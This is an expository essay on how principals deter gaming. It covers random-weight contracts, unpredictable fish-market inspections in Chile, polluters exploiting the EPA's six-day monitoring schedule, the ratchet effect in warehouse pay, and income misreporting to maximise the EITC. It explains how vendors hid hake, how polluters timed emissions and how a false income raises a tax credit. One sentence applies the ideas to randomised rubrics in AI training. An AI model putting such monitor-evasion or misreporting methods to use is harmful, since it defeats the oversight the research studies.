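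A little risk aversion isn't enough either. In the example, the employee does no work on the harder task until *r* exceeds about 0.40. Below that level, the insurance isn't worth the extra effort. The threshold rises as the harder task becomes more troublesome relative to the easier one. If the harder task were 1.5 times as troublesome, an employee with *r* = 1 would neglect it completely under the same contract.

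This is consistent with the earlier example, even though the risk-neutral agent there gave up a trick once the principal drew one of four indicators at random. The agent gave it up because the reward covered four indicators instead of one, and hiding the draw added nothing to the deterrent. The example compared the random draw with a reward of 10 on a single indicator that the agent knew. If the principal had instead published equal weights, so that each of the four indicators earned a certain 2.5, the trick would still bring in 2.5 and cost 4, and the agent would still refuse it.

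In the earlier example, honest work raised all four indicators at once, so covering more indicators made it more attractive than the trick. Ann has no such option, because winning customers doesn't raise her service score. Equal weights make both tasks pay the same, so the easier one is more attractive, and a risk-neutral Ann specialises in it whether the firm publishes the equal weights or tosses a coin.

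Many principals can use only one measure, so for them the right comparison is still with a single known indicator. An examiner can't test the whole syllabus, and a regulator may have money to check only one thing. Lazear's analysis of school tests assumes a similar limit on the number of topics. If the firm could afford only one score and announced that it would measure new customers, neither Ann nor Ben would do any service work. If it didn't reveal which task it would measure, a risk-averse employee would have a reason to do some of both. Ederer and colleagues therefore say that opacity becomes much more attractive when the principal can use only one measure. A risk-neutral employee, however, would still do only the easier task, which is different for Ann and Ben.

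So the argument for random weights must include a reason to think the agent is averse to risk. Bevan and Hood gave one for the NHS, where a manager could lose a job over a bad rating. Risk aversion is less obvious in a large company that faces many independent draws, since good and bad luck would roughly cancel out over the year. It is also doubtful in AI training with random rubrics, where a developer varies the criteria that determine a model's score, because training that raises the average score has no built-in penalty for risk.

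### When the firm should publish the weights

Ederer and colleagues prove that, for any random contract, some transparent contract does better if the employee has no private information, the employee is not risk-averse enough, or the firm does not need balanced effort across the tasks.

The firm doesn't need random weights if it knows which task the employee finds harder. If it knows that it has hired Ann, it can pay about 0.45 for new customers and 0.55 for service, and get 0.21 units of effort on each. The total effort is the same as under the random contract, but it is evenly divided and there is no risk from a coin toss. Random weights are also pointless when the employee finds both tasks equally hard, because equal published rates already make an even split acceptable.

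If the employee is not risk-averse enough to work on both tasks, the firm gets specialised effort from a random contract, just as it would from a published one, but still has to compensate the employee for whatever risk aversion they have.

Finally, the firm may not need much balance. When δ is no larger than λ, specialisation is efficient, so the firm has no reason to discourage it. With δ = 1, exact scores and *r* = 1, the random contract in the example is worth 0.107 to the firm, while the published contract in the table's first row is worth 0.124. Part of the difference is compensation for risk, but most of it arises because Ann spends effort on a task that employees like Ben could do more easily and that the firm doesn't particularly need from her.

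Even with all three ingredients, random weights don't always beat a published menu. Ederer and colleagues prove that random weights beat every published menu in three extreme cases, provided the firm needs balance enough: when the employee's preference between tasks is very weak, when risk aversion is very high and measurement error correspondingly small, and when the errors are either tiny or almost perfectly correlated. In each case the firm comes arbitrarily close to what it would earn if it could tell Ann from Ben. For less extreme conditions they rely on numerical examples, which give similar results. Random weights do better when the employee is more risk-averse and the firm needs balance more, and worse when the harder task is much harder than the other.

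All of these comparisons are between linear contracts, which is the paper's most important restriction. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that, for any random contract, some published nonlinear contract would give the employee the same incentives at a lower cost to the firm, but they set such contracts aside as too complicated. Many nonlinear formulas are, but some are simple. For example, a firm with exact scores could publish a rule that pays 1 for every point of the *lower* score. Both Ann and Ben would then put 0.21 units of effort into each task, and the firm would earn 0.103, as much as if it could tell them apart. The rule is harder to evaluate once scores contain errors, because an employee may lose pay through bad luck on either score. Still, the example suggests that a principal who wants balanced effort should first consider rewarding it openly.

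The model also assumes that a score rises gradually with effort. Glenn MacDonald and Leslie Marx published a similar model in 2001 in which each task either succeeds or fails. Ederer and colleagues point out that random weights would not reduce gaming in that model even if the employee were risk-averse, because effort changes only the chance of success, not its size, and so can't protect the employee against the random weights. The lesson is therefore limited for pass-or-fail targets such as the eight-minute ambulance response, although an organisation's overall pass rate may still rise gradually.

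### Does the firm have to keep its promise?

A firm that promises to toss a fair coin may be tempted to choose the weights itself. Ederer and colleagues find that the scheme can still work when the firm can't commit to the odds and picks them at the same time as the employee decides how to work. If employees expected new customers to count more often than service, Ann and Ben would both put more effort into new customers. The firm would then expect high scores there and would save money by rewarding service instead. Even odds are the only ones the firm would have no reason to change, and they lead to the same efforts as the coin toss.

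A firm could instead choose the formula after seeing the scores. It would pick the cheaper one, which gives the lower rate to whatever the employee did best. Ann would anticipate this and have one more reason not to specialise, since extra effort on new customers would make that score less likely to earn the high rate. Ederer and colleagues report that the gap between her efforts on the two tasks would be smaller than with the coin flip, her total effort would be the same, and she would bear less risk. They showed in an earlier version of their article that the firm would do at least as well this way.

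Discretion helps here because the choices that save the firm money also penalize imbalance. Principals with other interests might use it differently. For example, a government might choose hospital weights after the fact to make its own record look better.

The firm should also not offer a choice of odds. If employees could pick between a coin that favours new customers and one that favours service, Ann and Ben would each choose the coin that favoured their easier task. They would then face less uncertainty and balance their efforts less. Ederer and colleagues show that the firm does best with a single contract and even odds.

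With more than two tasks, the firm can draw a few at random and reward only those, which saves the cost of measuring the others. Drawing fewer tasks has much the same effect as lowering *k* in the two-task contract. It encourages employees to spread their effort, but makes their pay depend more on the measurement errors in the few scores that count.

### Taking the model to the laboratory

*Gaming and Stochastic Contracts* (Meyer and Gallo, 2021) describes a laboratory test of whether people actually insure themselves in this way, with participants acting as employers and employees. Margaret Meyer is one of the three economists who developed the model, and Edoardo Gallo is an economist at Cambridge.

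On the first two questions that the experiment addresses, the model predicts that random contracts will reduce gaming, and will reduce it more among risk-averse employees. As Meyer and Gallo explain, the model also predicts that employees under random contracts will do less work in total and bear more risk. In the example above, an employee with *r* = 1 does 0.43 units of work across the two tasks under the random contract, but would do 0.5 under a published contract with the same average rates.

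Because of this cost, the model makes no general prediction about the third question, whether employers earn more. Employers gain from better balance but lose from lower effort and the compensation they owe for risk, so the outcome depends on the numbers the experimenters choose. A rise in average profit in the laboratory would therefore support random contracts under those conditions, but it would not show that a firm with noisier scores or less risk-averse employees would also gain.

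Meyer and Gallo also ask whether employers choose random contracts when they can, and whether employees react badly when an employer adopts one. The model leaves out such a reaction. Its employee dislikes the risk but doesn't resent it, and will accept any contract that compensates for it. Some of the freelancers Rahman studied cut back their activity on a platform that hid their score. This is a reason to doubt that real employees always behave as the model assumes, though the freelancers faced a secret rule rather than a coin toss with known odds.

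The evidence is less developed than the theory. Five years after presenting the experiment at Oxford, Meyer (2026) lists it in her CV as a current project, separate from her publications and working papers. The size of any reduction in gaming matters for the choice between contracts, because a small reduction might not outweigh even a modest loss of effort.

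## Fish-market inspections in Chile on predictable and unpredictable days

Field evidence is easier to find for unpredictable checks, a simpler form of opacity than random pay weights. People know the rule and the penalty but not when anyone will check. A principal that can check only occasionally has to decide whether to announce the checks, and Lazear's comparison of pupils with drivers rests on a model of this choice. Researchers have since measured how fish vendors in Chile and polluters in the United States respond when they can predict which days will go unchecked.

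### When to announce the patrols

Suppose the police can patrol 10 miles of a 100-mile road. Speeding is worth 4 per mile to a driver, and the fine for speeding on a patrolled mile is 50. If the police announce where they will be, the driver obeys the limit on those 10 miles and speeds on the other 90. If they keep the locations secret, every mile has a 1 in 10 chance of a patrol. The expected fine for speeding is then 5 per mile, which is more than the 4 the driver gains, so the driver obeys the limit on the whole road.

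If the fine is only 30, the expected fine with secret patrols is 3 per mile, so the driver speeds everywhere, including past the police. Announced patrols still prevent speeding on 10 miles, because nobody will pay 30 to gain 4. The figures are invented, but they follow Lazear's reasoning. Secret patrols deter speeding only if the fine multiplied by the chance of meeting a patrol exceeds the gain from speeding, so with 10 of 100 miles patrolled, the fine must be more than 40.

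Secrecy works here even on a risk-neutral driver, whereas random pay weights had no effect on a risk-neutral employee. If the driver knows the police are patrolling a mile, a fine of just over 4 is enough to deter speeding there, so most of a fine of 50 is wasted. When the patrols are hidden, the rest of the fine helps deter speeding on miles the police can't reach. A fine of 30 is too small to do this for the whole road.

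Lazear's advice on school tests is based on the same reasoning. Pupils who find learning difficult gain a lot by not studying, just as a driver in a great hurry gains a lot by speeding, so a small chance that a topic will come up isn't enough to make them learn it.

The police can also reveal part of the plan. With a fine of 30, they could announce that all 10 miles of patrols will be somewhere within one 70-mile stretch. The expected fine there is 30 × 10/70, or about 4.3, so drivers obey the limit on all 70 miles, compared with 10 under full disclosure and none under full secrecy. In a related paper, *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005) show that police who want to minimise crime may do best with occasional periods of unusually heavy surveillance.

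These calculations assume that drivers know the odds of meeting a patrol and that any patrol they meet will catch them. In Chile's fish markets, sellers did not know the odds of an inspection, and an inspector's visit alone was not enough to catch them.

### A ban on selling hake

Low- and middle-income Chileans eat more Pacific hake than any other fish, and overfishing has badly depleted it. The government bans catching and selling hake every September, when it reproduces. The national fisheries service, Sernapesca, can't easily police thousands of small boats at night, so it concentrates on vendors at outdoor markets. In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) report a randomized trial they ran with Sernapesca during the September 2015 ban.

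Vendors in these markets travel in groups, called circuits, that set up in different neighbourhoods on different days of the week. A vendor might sell at one market on Wednesdays and Sundays and at another on Tuesdays and Fridays. The trial covered all 106 circuits in five central regions of Chile, apart from the city of Santiago. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak randomly assigned 83 circuits to inspections and the other 23 to none. Vendors caught selling hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

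Inspectors visited 39 circuits on a regular weekly schedule, such as Monday and Wednesday at 9 a.m., and 44 on days the researchers chose at random. The researchers also varied how often inspectors came, planning one visit a week for 49 circuits and more than one, usually two, for the other 34. Nobody published the regular schedules, so vendors had to work them out from the visits. The inspectors didn't know they were part of an experiment.

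To measure illegal sales, the researchers sent 29 mystery shoppers to the markets. Most were women in their forties, chosen because they resembled the usual customers. The shoppers tried to buy hake, asking for it even when none was on display. They made about 900 visits to stalls during the month and didn't know which markets were due for inspections.

### Random days worked better than regular ones

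Hake became scarcer everywhere during the month. In the comparison markets, the share of stalls where a shopper could buy it fell by 36 percentage points. The table shows how much further this share fell in circuits with each type of inspection. Every inspected circuit counts once under timing and once under frequency. An estimate smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

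| Inspections | Circuits | Additional fall in stalls selling hake (percentage points) | Standard error | Cost per fish saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular days | 39 | 6.0 | 8.3 | $13.11 |
| Random days | 44 | 19.2 | 9.4 | $4.51 |
| More than one visit a week | 34 | 7.0 | 9.5 | $17.79 |
| One visit a week | 49 | 16.2 | 9.0 | $4.13 |

Inspections on random days reduced sales by about three times as much as inspections on regular days. If timing made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance about 4 per cent of the time. Inspecting on random days cost Sernapesca about 10 per cent more because it had to keep inspectors on call, but the extra cost was small relative to the additional effect.

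The number of visits doesn't explain the difference. The random schedule produced an average of about 2.7 visits per circuit and the regular schedule about 2.4. Inspectors made fewer visits than planned, and these averages include the roughly three in ten assigned circuits where they recorded none.

The comparison with uninspected markets is less reliable because only nine circuits had neither inspections nor the information campaign tested at the same time. Hake was also somewhat less common in these circuits at the start of the month, although this could be chance. The trial is therefore better evidence for the advantage of random days over regular ones than for the size of either schedule's effect.

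Vendors who faced regular inspections seem to have moved their illegal sales to safer days and places. In the second half of the month, the same vendor was more likely to sell hake on weekdays when inspectors had not come than on weekdays when they had. Sales fell by 9 percentage points more in circuits where inspectors had spread their visits over different markets than in circuits where they kept returning to one. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak treat the comparison between circuits as suggestive, because Sernapesca chose which market to visit within each circuit, partly for convenience.

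Their mathematical model of the vendors includes a version of Lazear's reservation about secrecy. If inspectors can visit often enough to deter sales at every market, they should visit each market with equal probability. If they can't, spreading the visits deters nobody in the long run, and they do better concentrating on one market and accepting that vendors will sell at the others. A fine of two weeks' earnings made random visits the better choice in Chile. A regulator with smaller fines or fewer inspectors might find that predictable visits work better.

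### What vendors learned from each visit

Inspections reduced open sales of fresh hake more than they reduced total sales. In markets with inspections but no information campaign, the share of stalls displaying fresh hake fell 17.8 percentage points more than in the comparison markets. When the researchers also counted hake that vendors had hidden or claimed was frozen, the difference was 13.0 points, which could be due to chance.

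During the ban, some vendors kept hake in a cooler behind their price board. Others put it on ice and claimed to have caught it in August, before the ban. The ban also covered frozen hake, but inspectors were lenient about it. Many vendors told the mystery shoppers that their "frozen" hake was fresh, and stalls without a freezer were, if anything, more likely to sell "frozen" hake. Inspectors found illegal hake at 11 per cent of the stalls they checked, about a third of the rate at which the shoppers found it.

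Few vendors used these tricks at the start of the month, but by the end nearly 70 per cent of the stalls still selling hake in areas with inspections were hiding it or passing it off as frozen. After a fourth visit, almost every vendor who still sold hake used one of the tricks. The shoppers found no vendors using either trick in uninspected markets more than 10 kilometres from any inspected one. In uninspected markets closer to the inspections, about 4 per cent of vendors did, which suggests that vendors there had heard about the tricks.

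Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak use their model to explain why more frequent inspections might do less good. Suppose a vendor earns 10 from a day's hake sales, the fine is 100, and she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of an inspection. Selling openly would cost her 20 in expected fines, so she doesn't sell. If she learns to hide the fish so well that inspectors miss it 60 per cent of the time, her expected fine falls to 8. Hiding the fish also costs her 1, because fewer customers notice it, so she makes a profit of 1 and goes back to selling.

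In general, selling hidden fish pays if

*v* − *pF*(1 − *g*) − *c* > 0,

where *v* is the profit from the fish, *p* the vendor's estimate of the chance of an inspection, *F* the fine, *g* the chance that the trick works and *c* its cost. Every visit changes two of these numbers. The vendor raises *p*, because inspectors evidently come more often than she thought, and this discourages her from selling. She also learns where inspectors look and which excuses they accept, so *g* rises, and this encourages her. If she now puts the chance of an inspection at 25 per cent, a trick that works 60 per cent of the time leaves her with a loss of 1. She will start selling again only once it works more than 64 per cent of the time.

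In the model, more frequent visits can therefore either help or harm in the short run. In one of Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's simulations, inspectors come on 50 per cent of days in one group of markets and 30 per cent in another, and vendors become good at evasion after about six visits. The sixth visit comes after 12 days on average in the first group and after 20 days in the second. The more frequent inspections reduce sales faster at first, but do worse than the less frequent ones between about day 12 and day 24. After that they do better again, because vendors in both groups know how to evade inspectors and the first group still faces more inspections.

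The evidence from the markets supports this explanation only weakly. Circuits with frequent visits had similar sales to the others early in the month and higher sales by the end, as the model would suggest. But the overall difference of 9.2 points between frequent and infrequent visits could easily be chance. A gap at least that large would arise 28 per cent of the time if frequency made no difference, and the data are also compatible with frequent visits working somewhat better. The researchers registered the trial in advance, but not their tests of the learning model. VoxDev's *Catch and release* (2021), a short research summary, says that less frequent enforcement increased compliance, which is a firmer conclusion than the data support. The trial does show that Sernapesca paid nearly twice as much for frequent visits and got no detectable benefit from them.

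The idea that checks can teach people to cheat has some support in theory. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2019), an earlier version of the study, draws on a model by the economist Deniz Okat in which people can learn how the auditor works each time they are audited. In that model, an auditor can deter more fraud by auditing less often, even if audits cost nothing.

Random inspection days keep vendors from predicting the next visit, but they don't hide how inspectors work. A vendor can still see that the inspector didn't open the cooler, and she learns more about the method with every visit. Changing the method between visits would slow this learning, although the Chilean trial didn't test that. Some weaknesses can be fixed without secrecy. If inspectors had fined vendors for frozen hake, as the ban allowed, claiming that the fish was caught in August wouldn't have helped even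 vendors who knew exactly how inspections worked.

### Telling the customers instead

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak also tested a way of reducing sales that didn't depend on hiding anything from vendors. Sernapesca sent letters to about 20,000 addresses in 102 neighbourhoods, handed out 80,000 flyers and put up 3,000 posters to tell people that hake was in danger and ask them not to eat it in September.

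In the model, a campaign like this lowers *v*, the profit from selling hake. Vendors can't avoid this effect by hiding fish from inspectors, because the campaign changes customers' behavior. The mystery shoppers found no hidden or "frozen" hake in markets that had only the campaign. The share of stalls selling hake in any form fell by 13.1 percentage points more than in the comparison markets, about two-thirds of the effect of inspections on random days. Each fish saved cost $4.98, compared with $4.51 for inspections on random days.

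The estimated effect of the campaign is uncertain too. It has a standard error of 7.4 points and depends on how the researchers classified the markets. They counted a market as part of the campaign if most neighbourhoods in its municipality had received the leaflets, because many customers came from other neighbourhoods. When they counted only markets whose own neighbourhood had received them, the estimated effect fell to 7.0 points, which could be due to chance. Combining the campaign with inspections had no clear added benefit.

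The Chilean government expanded the campaign the following year and ran similar ones for three other species. Inspections on random days had appeared to cost slightly less per fish saved, but the trial lasted only one month, and vendors might have found new ways around them. The campaign was also easier to repeat because Sernapesca had already designed the materials. A principal can use this approach only if someone other than the agent can reduce the gain from breaking the rule, as customers can by refusing to buy illegal fish.

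### Air monitors that run every sixth day

Vendors in Chile had to infer when inspectors would come, but American polluters can look up when the air will be monitored. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits the concentration of small particles in the air and uses monitoring sites to judge whether each county meets the limits. Running a site every day costs about twice as much as running it every sixth day, so many sites follow the cheaper schedule. The EPA publishes each year's monitoring dates in advance.

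*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite measurements to compare pollution on monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 sites that were monitored every sixth day. Between 2001 and 2013, pollution was on average 1.6 per cent higher on unmonitored days, a gap about as large as the difference between weekdays and weekends. Pollution was flat across the five unmonitored days and dropped on the sixth.

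The six-day cycle makes this convincing evidence of gaming. Neither the weather nor the working week repeats every six days, so the pattern is hard to explain without the monitoring schedule. Zou found no such gap around sites that ran every day. He also examined 490 places where a six-day monitor in the EPA's network had been retired. The gap was about 2.1 per cent while the monitors ran and disappeared after they were gone, mainly because pollution rose on the days they would have run.

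The gap was much larger than average, at more than 7 per cent, when a county's particle pollution in the previous month had exceeded the EPA's annual limit, and there was no gap when pollution was far below the limit. A county that breaks the limits faces stricter rules for its factories and can lose federal money for roads, so it has the most reason to game the schedule when it is close to failing.

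Local governments may have helped to coordinate the response. Many issue public warnings on days when they expect bad air, asking people to drive less and save energy. Zou found that they were about 10 per cent more likely to issue a warning on a monitored day, though this increase would account for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings he studied. Factories probably contributed as well. Large gaps were more common in counties with many wood-products manufacturers, which usually have spare capacity and can shift production between days more easily than power stations can.

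The study shows that people exploit a schedule they know, but it doesn't show how much better a hidden one would work, because no sites followed a random schedule. Zou doubts that randomization would be practical. Staff have to collect the monitors' filters and analyse them in a laboratory, which is difficult to organise at short notice. The EPA could draw random dates at the start of the year, but it would have to tell the local agencies that run the sites, and they might pass the dates on to polluters.

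Zou suggests monitoring more often instead. At sites monitored every third day, the gap was below 0.3 per cent and could have been zero, although he found signs of gaming at some of them too. In the fish markets, by contrast, more frequent visits brought no clear benefit. One likely reason for the difference is that polluters who already have the full calendar learn little from extra monitoring days, which leave them fewer days to pollute unobserved. Fish vendors could also learn inspectors' habits, such as leaving coolers unopened or accepting claims that fish was caught in August, whereas an air filter has no such habits. The comparison is only suggestive because the EPA didn't assign schedules at random and tended to monitor more polluted places more often.

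Continuous monitoring would remove the safe days, but it wouldn't help if the people running a monitor could switch it off. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested more than 1,300 American pollution monitors for strategic shutdowns and found suspicious clusters in 14 metropolitan areas.

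## Pay and tax rules that are published but not understood

American polluters could see from the EPA's monitoring calendar which days would be unmonitored. Other published rules are harder to exploit because the agent has to work out what they imply. Even when an employer explains a pay scheme to every worker, or a government publishes a tax schedule, many people will still miss the part that makes gaming profitable.

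### How a moving target rewards slow work

Many employers pay a bonus for output above a target and raise the target for workers who beat it. This gives workers a reason to hold back so that their targets don't rise. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*.

Suppose a worker earns 1 for each item she produces above a weekly target of 100. She values the effort at 0.3 for each of items 101 to 110 and at 0.7 for each of items 111 to 120, and she can't produce more than 120 a week. If the target stays at 100 for two weeks, every item above it is worth the effort, so she produces 120 each week.

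Now suppose her employer sets the second week's target halfway between 100 and her first-week output. An extra item in the first week still earns her 1, but it raises the next target by half an item and so costs her 0.5 later. The remaining 0.5 covers effort worth 0.3 but not 0.7. She does best to stop at 110 in the first week, which makes the next target 105, and then produce 120. Her bonuses are 10 and 15, which leaves her with 12 after subtracting her effort. If she overlooks the link between the weeks and produces 120 in both, her bonuses are 20 and 10, which leaves her with 10. She is 2 worse off, and the employer gets ten more items.

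Holding back is a form of gaming. The employer uses past output to judge how hard the work is, so a worker who produces less makes the work seem harder than it is and gets an easier target.

### A warehouse that tied targets to past speed

Abeler, Huffman and Raymond (2025), in *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality, and Effort Provision*, tested whether workers notice this incentive. They ran two trials in a warehouse where workers collect products for online orders and scan each one. Most workers had only a high-school education.

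The firm had divided the work into 75 tasks and set a target number of scans per hour for each. A worker who made 600 scans on a task with a target of 100 an hour earned six "standard" hours, however long the work took. Workers received no bonus for their first 26 standard hours in a week, a bonus for each further standard hour up to 44, and nothing extra after that. The bonus averaged about 10 per cent of weekly pay.

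Workers clearly understood that faster work earned more. When the firm introduced the bonus, with fixed targets, output per hour rose by about 12.5 per cent relative to a second warehouse where the pay scheme didn't change.

The firm then wanted targets that would adjust to workers' abilities and to changes in the tasks. For the main trial, the researchers randomly divided 40 weekly cohorts of new workers into two groups. Both groups had the same targets and bonuses in weeks 4 to 6. The 631 workers in one group knew that each of their targets for weeks 7 to 9 would be halfway between their own speed in weeks 4 to 6 and the average speed of experienced workers. The 663 in the other group knew that their speed would not affect their targets for weeks 7 to 9. The firm explained these arrangements in detail.

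The workers with a reason to slow down produced only 0.1 per cent less than the others, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.2 per cent less to 1.0 per cent more. Workers who left before week 9 had less to gain from slowing down. Among those who stayed longer, the reduction in week 6 was 0.5 per cent, which could also be due to chance.

### How much slower should they have been?

A small reduction might have been sensible if the workers enjoyed working fast or feared dismissal. Abeler and colleagues therefore used a mathematical model to calculate what a worker who fully understood the scheme would have done. For a worker who earns a bonus in both periods, the best effort in the first period satisfies

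*w*/*T*₁ + *a* = *c*′(*e*₁) + ψ × δ*we*₂ / (2*T*₂²).

The left side is what she gains from a little more effort. It is the sum of the extra bonus, which depends on the bonus rate *w* and the current target *T*₁, and *a*, which covers other motives such as pride in the work or job security. On the right, *c*′(*e*₁) is the burden of the extra effort, and the last term is the bonus she loses later because that effort raises her next target, *T*₂. This term depends on her later effort *e*₂ and on δ, the weight she gives to the future. The number ψ is the share of this loss she takes into account. If ψ is 1, she understands the scheme fully, and if it is 0, she works as if her next target were fixed.

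Abeler and colleagues chose the model's other values to match how similar workers had responded to the bonus when targets were fixed, and how hard workers in the trial worked in weeks 7 to 9. Several combinations of values fit these data. They calculated that a worker with ψ = 1 would have reduced her effort by at least 5 per cent, and by about 70 per cent if effort responds to pay as weakly as other studies suggest.

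The larger figure comes from the 26-hour threshold. A worker who falls below it earns no bonus that week however slow she is, so she may as well slow down a lot and get a much easier target. Few real workers would dare to work at a third of their normal speed. When the researchers assumed that nobody would slow down by more than 20 per cent, the smallest predicted reduction was 2.3 per cent. Even this is larger than the trial's confidence intervals allow, so the evidence that workers missed the incentive doesn't depend on the 70 per cent figure.

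A second trial gave 1,447 workers ten months to learn. Each month, the firm set everyone's target for a task at the treatment group's average speed in the previous month. The treatment group worked 1.0 per cent slower than the control group on average, and 1.3 per cent slower by the end, although the increase could be due to chance. This trial is weaker evidence that workers misunderstood the rule, because one worker could move the average only slightly. Even a worker who understood the rule had little reason to slow down unless others did too.

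### A simpler rule for the same workforce

In an online experiment, 430 of the firm's workers earned money by clicking a button as often as they could in 90-second periods. The researchers told them that the firm would not see their results, so they had no reason to fear dismissal.

The researchers gave 141 of them a version of the warehouse rule. Their target was 300 clicks in the first period. In the second, it was halfway between each worker's first-period clicks and a number drawn from 285, 300 and 315. Another 140 had a blunter rule. Their target stayed at 300, but the researchers subtracted their first-period earnings from their second-period earnings, so clicking in the first period earned them nothing overall. Both groups did the two periods twice. The remaining workers had fixed targets throughout.

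Under the warehouse rule, workers averaged 441 clicks when they had a reason to hold back. The model's highest prediction for a worker who fully understood the rule was about 400. Under the blunter rule, they averaged 338, close to the predicted 347. Afterwards, the researchers asked workers what strategy would earn the most money. Only 19 per cent of those under the warehouse rule showed any sign of having noticed the reason to hold back, compared with 44 per cent under the blunter rule.

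The two rules penalise early work differently, so the drop from 441 clicks to 338 doesn't measure comprehension alone. If a worker makes 470 clicks in each period, roughly the average with fixed targets, the warehouse rule takes back about half of what one more click in the first period earns, while the blunter rule takes back all of it. Comparing each group with its own prediction is therefore more informative, and the result agrees with what workers said about strategy.

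### What made the incentive hard to see

Abeler and colleagues repeated the experiment with 571 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They gave another 238 people one of two intermediate rules, so that each rule in the table adds one complication to the rule above it. The second column shows average clicks in the periods when people could earn more by holding back, and the third shows the model's prediction for someone who fully understood the rule.

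| Rule | Average clicks | Predicted clicks | Mentioned the reason to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract first-period earnings later | 211 | 204 | 80% |
| Add a random element to the later target | 247 | 204 | 71% |
| Make early clicks raise the later target instead of reducing later earnings | 362 | 0 | 58% |
| Describe the effect in standard minutes instead of money (the warehouse rule) | 425 | 0 | 40% |

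People responded less to the incentive when their pay included a random element, even though that element came from such a narrow range that it hardly affected what anyone earned.

Clicks rose most when early work changed the later target. When the researchers only subtracted earnings, people could choose their effort for each period separately. When the target changed, the best effort in one period depended on effort in the other, so people had to consider the two together. With ten possible levels of effort in each period, they would have to compare up to 100 combinations instead of 20 levels.

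The evidence on wording is less clear. Describing the effect in standard minutes instead of money made a statistically significant difference, but in a separate test, describing the whole scheme in money had a negligible effect. The researchers also added the complications in only one order. The random element, for example, might have less effect in a scheme that already had a moving target.

### Who noticed

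The researchers gave the warehouse workers the Cognitive Reflection Test, three questions that each have an obvious but wrong answer. Under the warehouse rule, workers who got at most one question right hardly responded to the incentive to hold back, while those who got two or three right slowed down. Under the blunter rule, even low scorers slowed down, though high scorers slowed down more.

Other kinds of ability mattered less. Workers who were better at reasoning backwards from the end of a simple game were no more likely to hold back, and workers with more schooling responded more strongly only under the blunter rule. Abeler and colleagues had not registered these comparisons in advance, and only one of their three measures of cognitive ability predicted the response, so the result could have been a fluke. But they found the same relationship among the Mechanical Turk workers, who had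 higher scores on average and also held back more. In representative samples of the population, 64 per cent of people get at most one question on the test right.

The researchers also scored 154 workers on how clearly they had noticed the incentive online, and compared these scores with the same workers' behaviour in the ten-month warehouse trial. Workers who scored one standard deviation higher slowed down by about 6 percentage points more in the warehouse. So a few workers probably understood the warehouse scheme and responded to it, even though behaviour barely changed on average.

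### Profiting from what workers miss

The complexity of the warehouse rule hid the incentive to game it but not the reward for working faster, so it was much less costly to the firm than a secret score, which can leave people unsure how to do well. Abeler and colleagues recommend that firms use complexity only in the parts of a contract that discourage effort and keep the parts that encourage it clear.

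The firm was open about the rule, and some of its managers seem not to have noticed the ratchet effect at first. But it wouldn't let the researchers test a more transparent version in the warehouse because it feared that workers would slow down. From then on, it knowingly relied on workers not understanding a rule they had been told. An early abstract of the study, Abeler, Huffman and Raymond's *Complexity and the Ratchet Effect*, considers whether firms could add complexity deliberately for this purpose.

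Whether this is fair depends partly on whether it leaves the workers worse off. UKRI's *Dynamic incentives and productivity*, a summary of a research grant from the British public funding body, predicted that workers would benefit from higher bonuses, but a higher bonus may not make up for the extra effort. The worker in the two-week example earned 5 more when she overlooked the link between the weeks, but was still worse off by 2. In the model, the warehouse workers' loss from misunderstanding the scheme is at least about 6 per cent of an average weekly bonus.

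The firm might have offered a different scheme to workers who understood it. Abeler and colleagues calculated what it would have offered, assuming that it could adjust targets but not the hourly wage. In all their calculations, the firm earns more when workers don't understand the scheme, and so do the firm and workers combined. Workers also gain from not understanding in some of the calculations, but only when effort responds to pay much more strongly than in the studies the researchers cite. With the values they consider reasonable, the firm would have offered workers who understood the scheme a target about 15 per cent lower, and those workers would have been better off.

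It is also unclear how long the firm could rely on workers not understanding the rule. Warehouse workers learned little in ten months, whereas fish vendors in Chile learned to evade inspectors within weeks, possibly because a vendor finds out immediately whether a trick has worked, while a worker sees only a later target that also depends on other people's speed. But one worker who understood the rule could explain it to the others.

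The firm also could not conclude from steady output that nobody was learning. On Mechanical Turk, behaviour under the warehouse rule was consistent with people taking 85 per cent of the later loss into account (ψ = 0.85), yet they averaged 425 clicks when the best choice was none. In the model, raising ψ from a low level has little effect on effort, but at around 0.85 the best choice suddenly falls to zero. The size of the drop depends on the model's assumptions, but it suggests that workers could learn most of a rule before their behaviour changed much, and then change it abruptly.

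### A tax credit that some neighbourhoods understood

People can also learn how to exploit a public rule from those around them. The Earned Income Tax Credit is a payment the American government makes through the tax system to people with low earnings, mainly parents. Under its public schedule for 2009, an unmarried parent of two received 40 cents for every dollar earned up to $12,570, for a maximum credit of $5,028. The credit stayed at that level until income reached $16,420 and then fell by about 21 cents per dollar.

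A self-employed parent can exploit this schedule by reporting a false income. Suppose she earned $8,000. Each extra dollar she reports up to $12,570 adds 40 cents to her credit and about 14 cents to her payroll tax. If she invents $4,570 of income to reach $12,570, she gains about $1,180, ignoring other taxes and credits. Reporting any more would only increase her tax. Someone who earned well over $12,570 could gain by reporting less.

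Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Emmanuel Saez (2013) used tax records to study who took advantage of the Earned Income Tax Credit's rules in *Using Differences in Knowledge across Neighborhoods to Uncover the Impacts of the EITC on Earnings*. In some neighbourhoods, many self-employed parents reported almost exactly the income that gave them the largest tax refund, while in others hardly any did, although the federal schedule was the same.

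Chetty, Friedman and Saez used this clustering as their measure of local knowledge. For each postal area, they calculated the share of people claiming the credit who were self-employed and reported an income at the most profitable point. They didn't ask claimants what they knew about the credit, so the measure alone can't distinguish a neighbourhood where people understand the credit from one where people are more willing to lie about their income.

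People who moved house provide better evidence that knowledge was responsible. Those who moved to a neighbourhood with more clustering became more likely to report the most profitable income, but those who moved to one with less clustering did not go back to reporting other incomes. One would expect this if people learn about the schedule from those around them and remember it after they leave. If they were copying local standards of honesty, those who moved to a neighbourhood with less clustering should have changed too.

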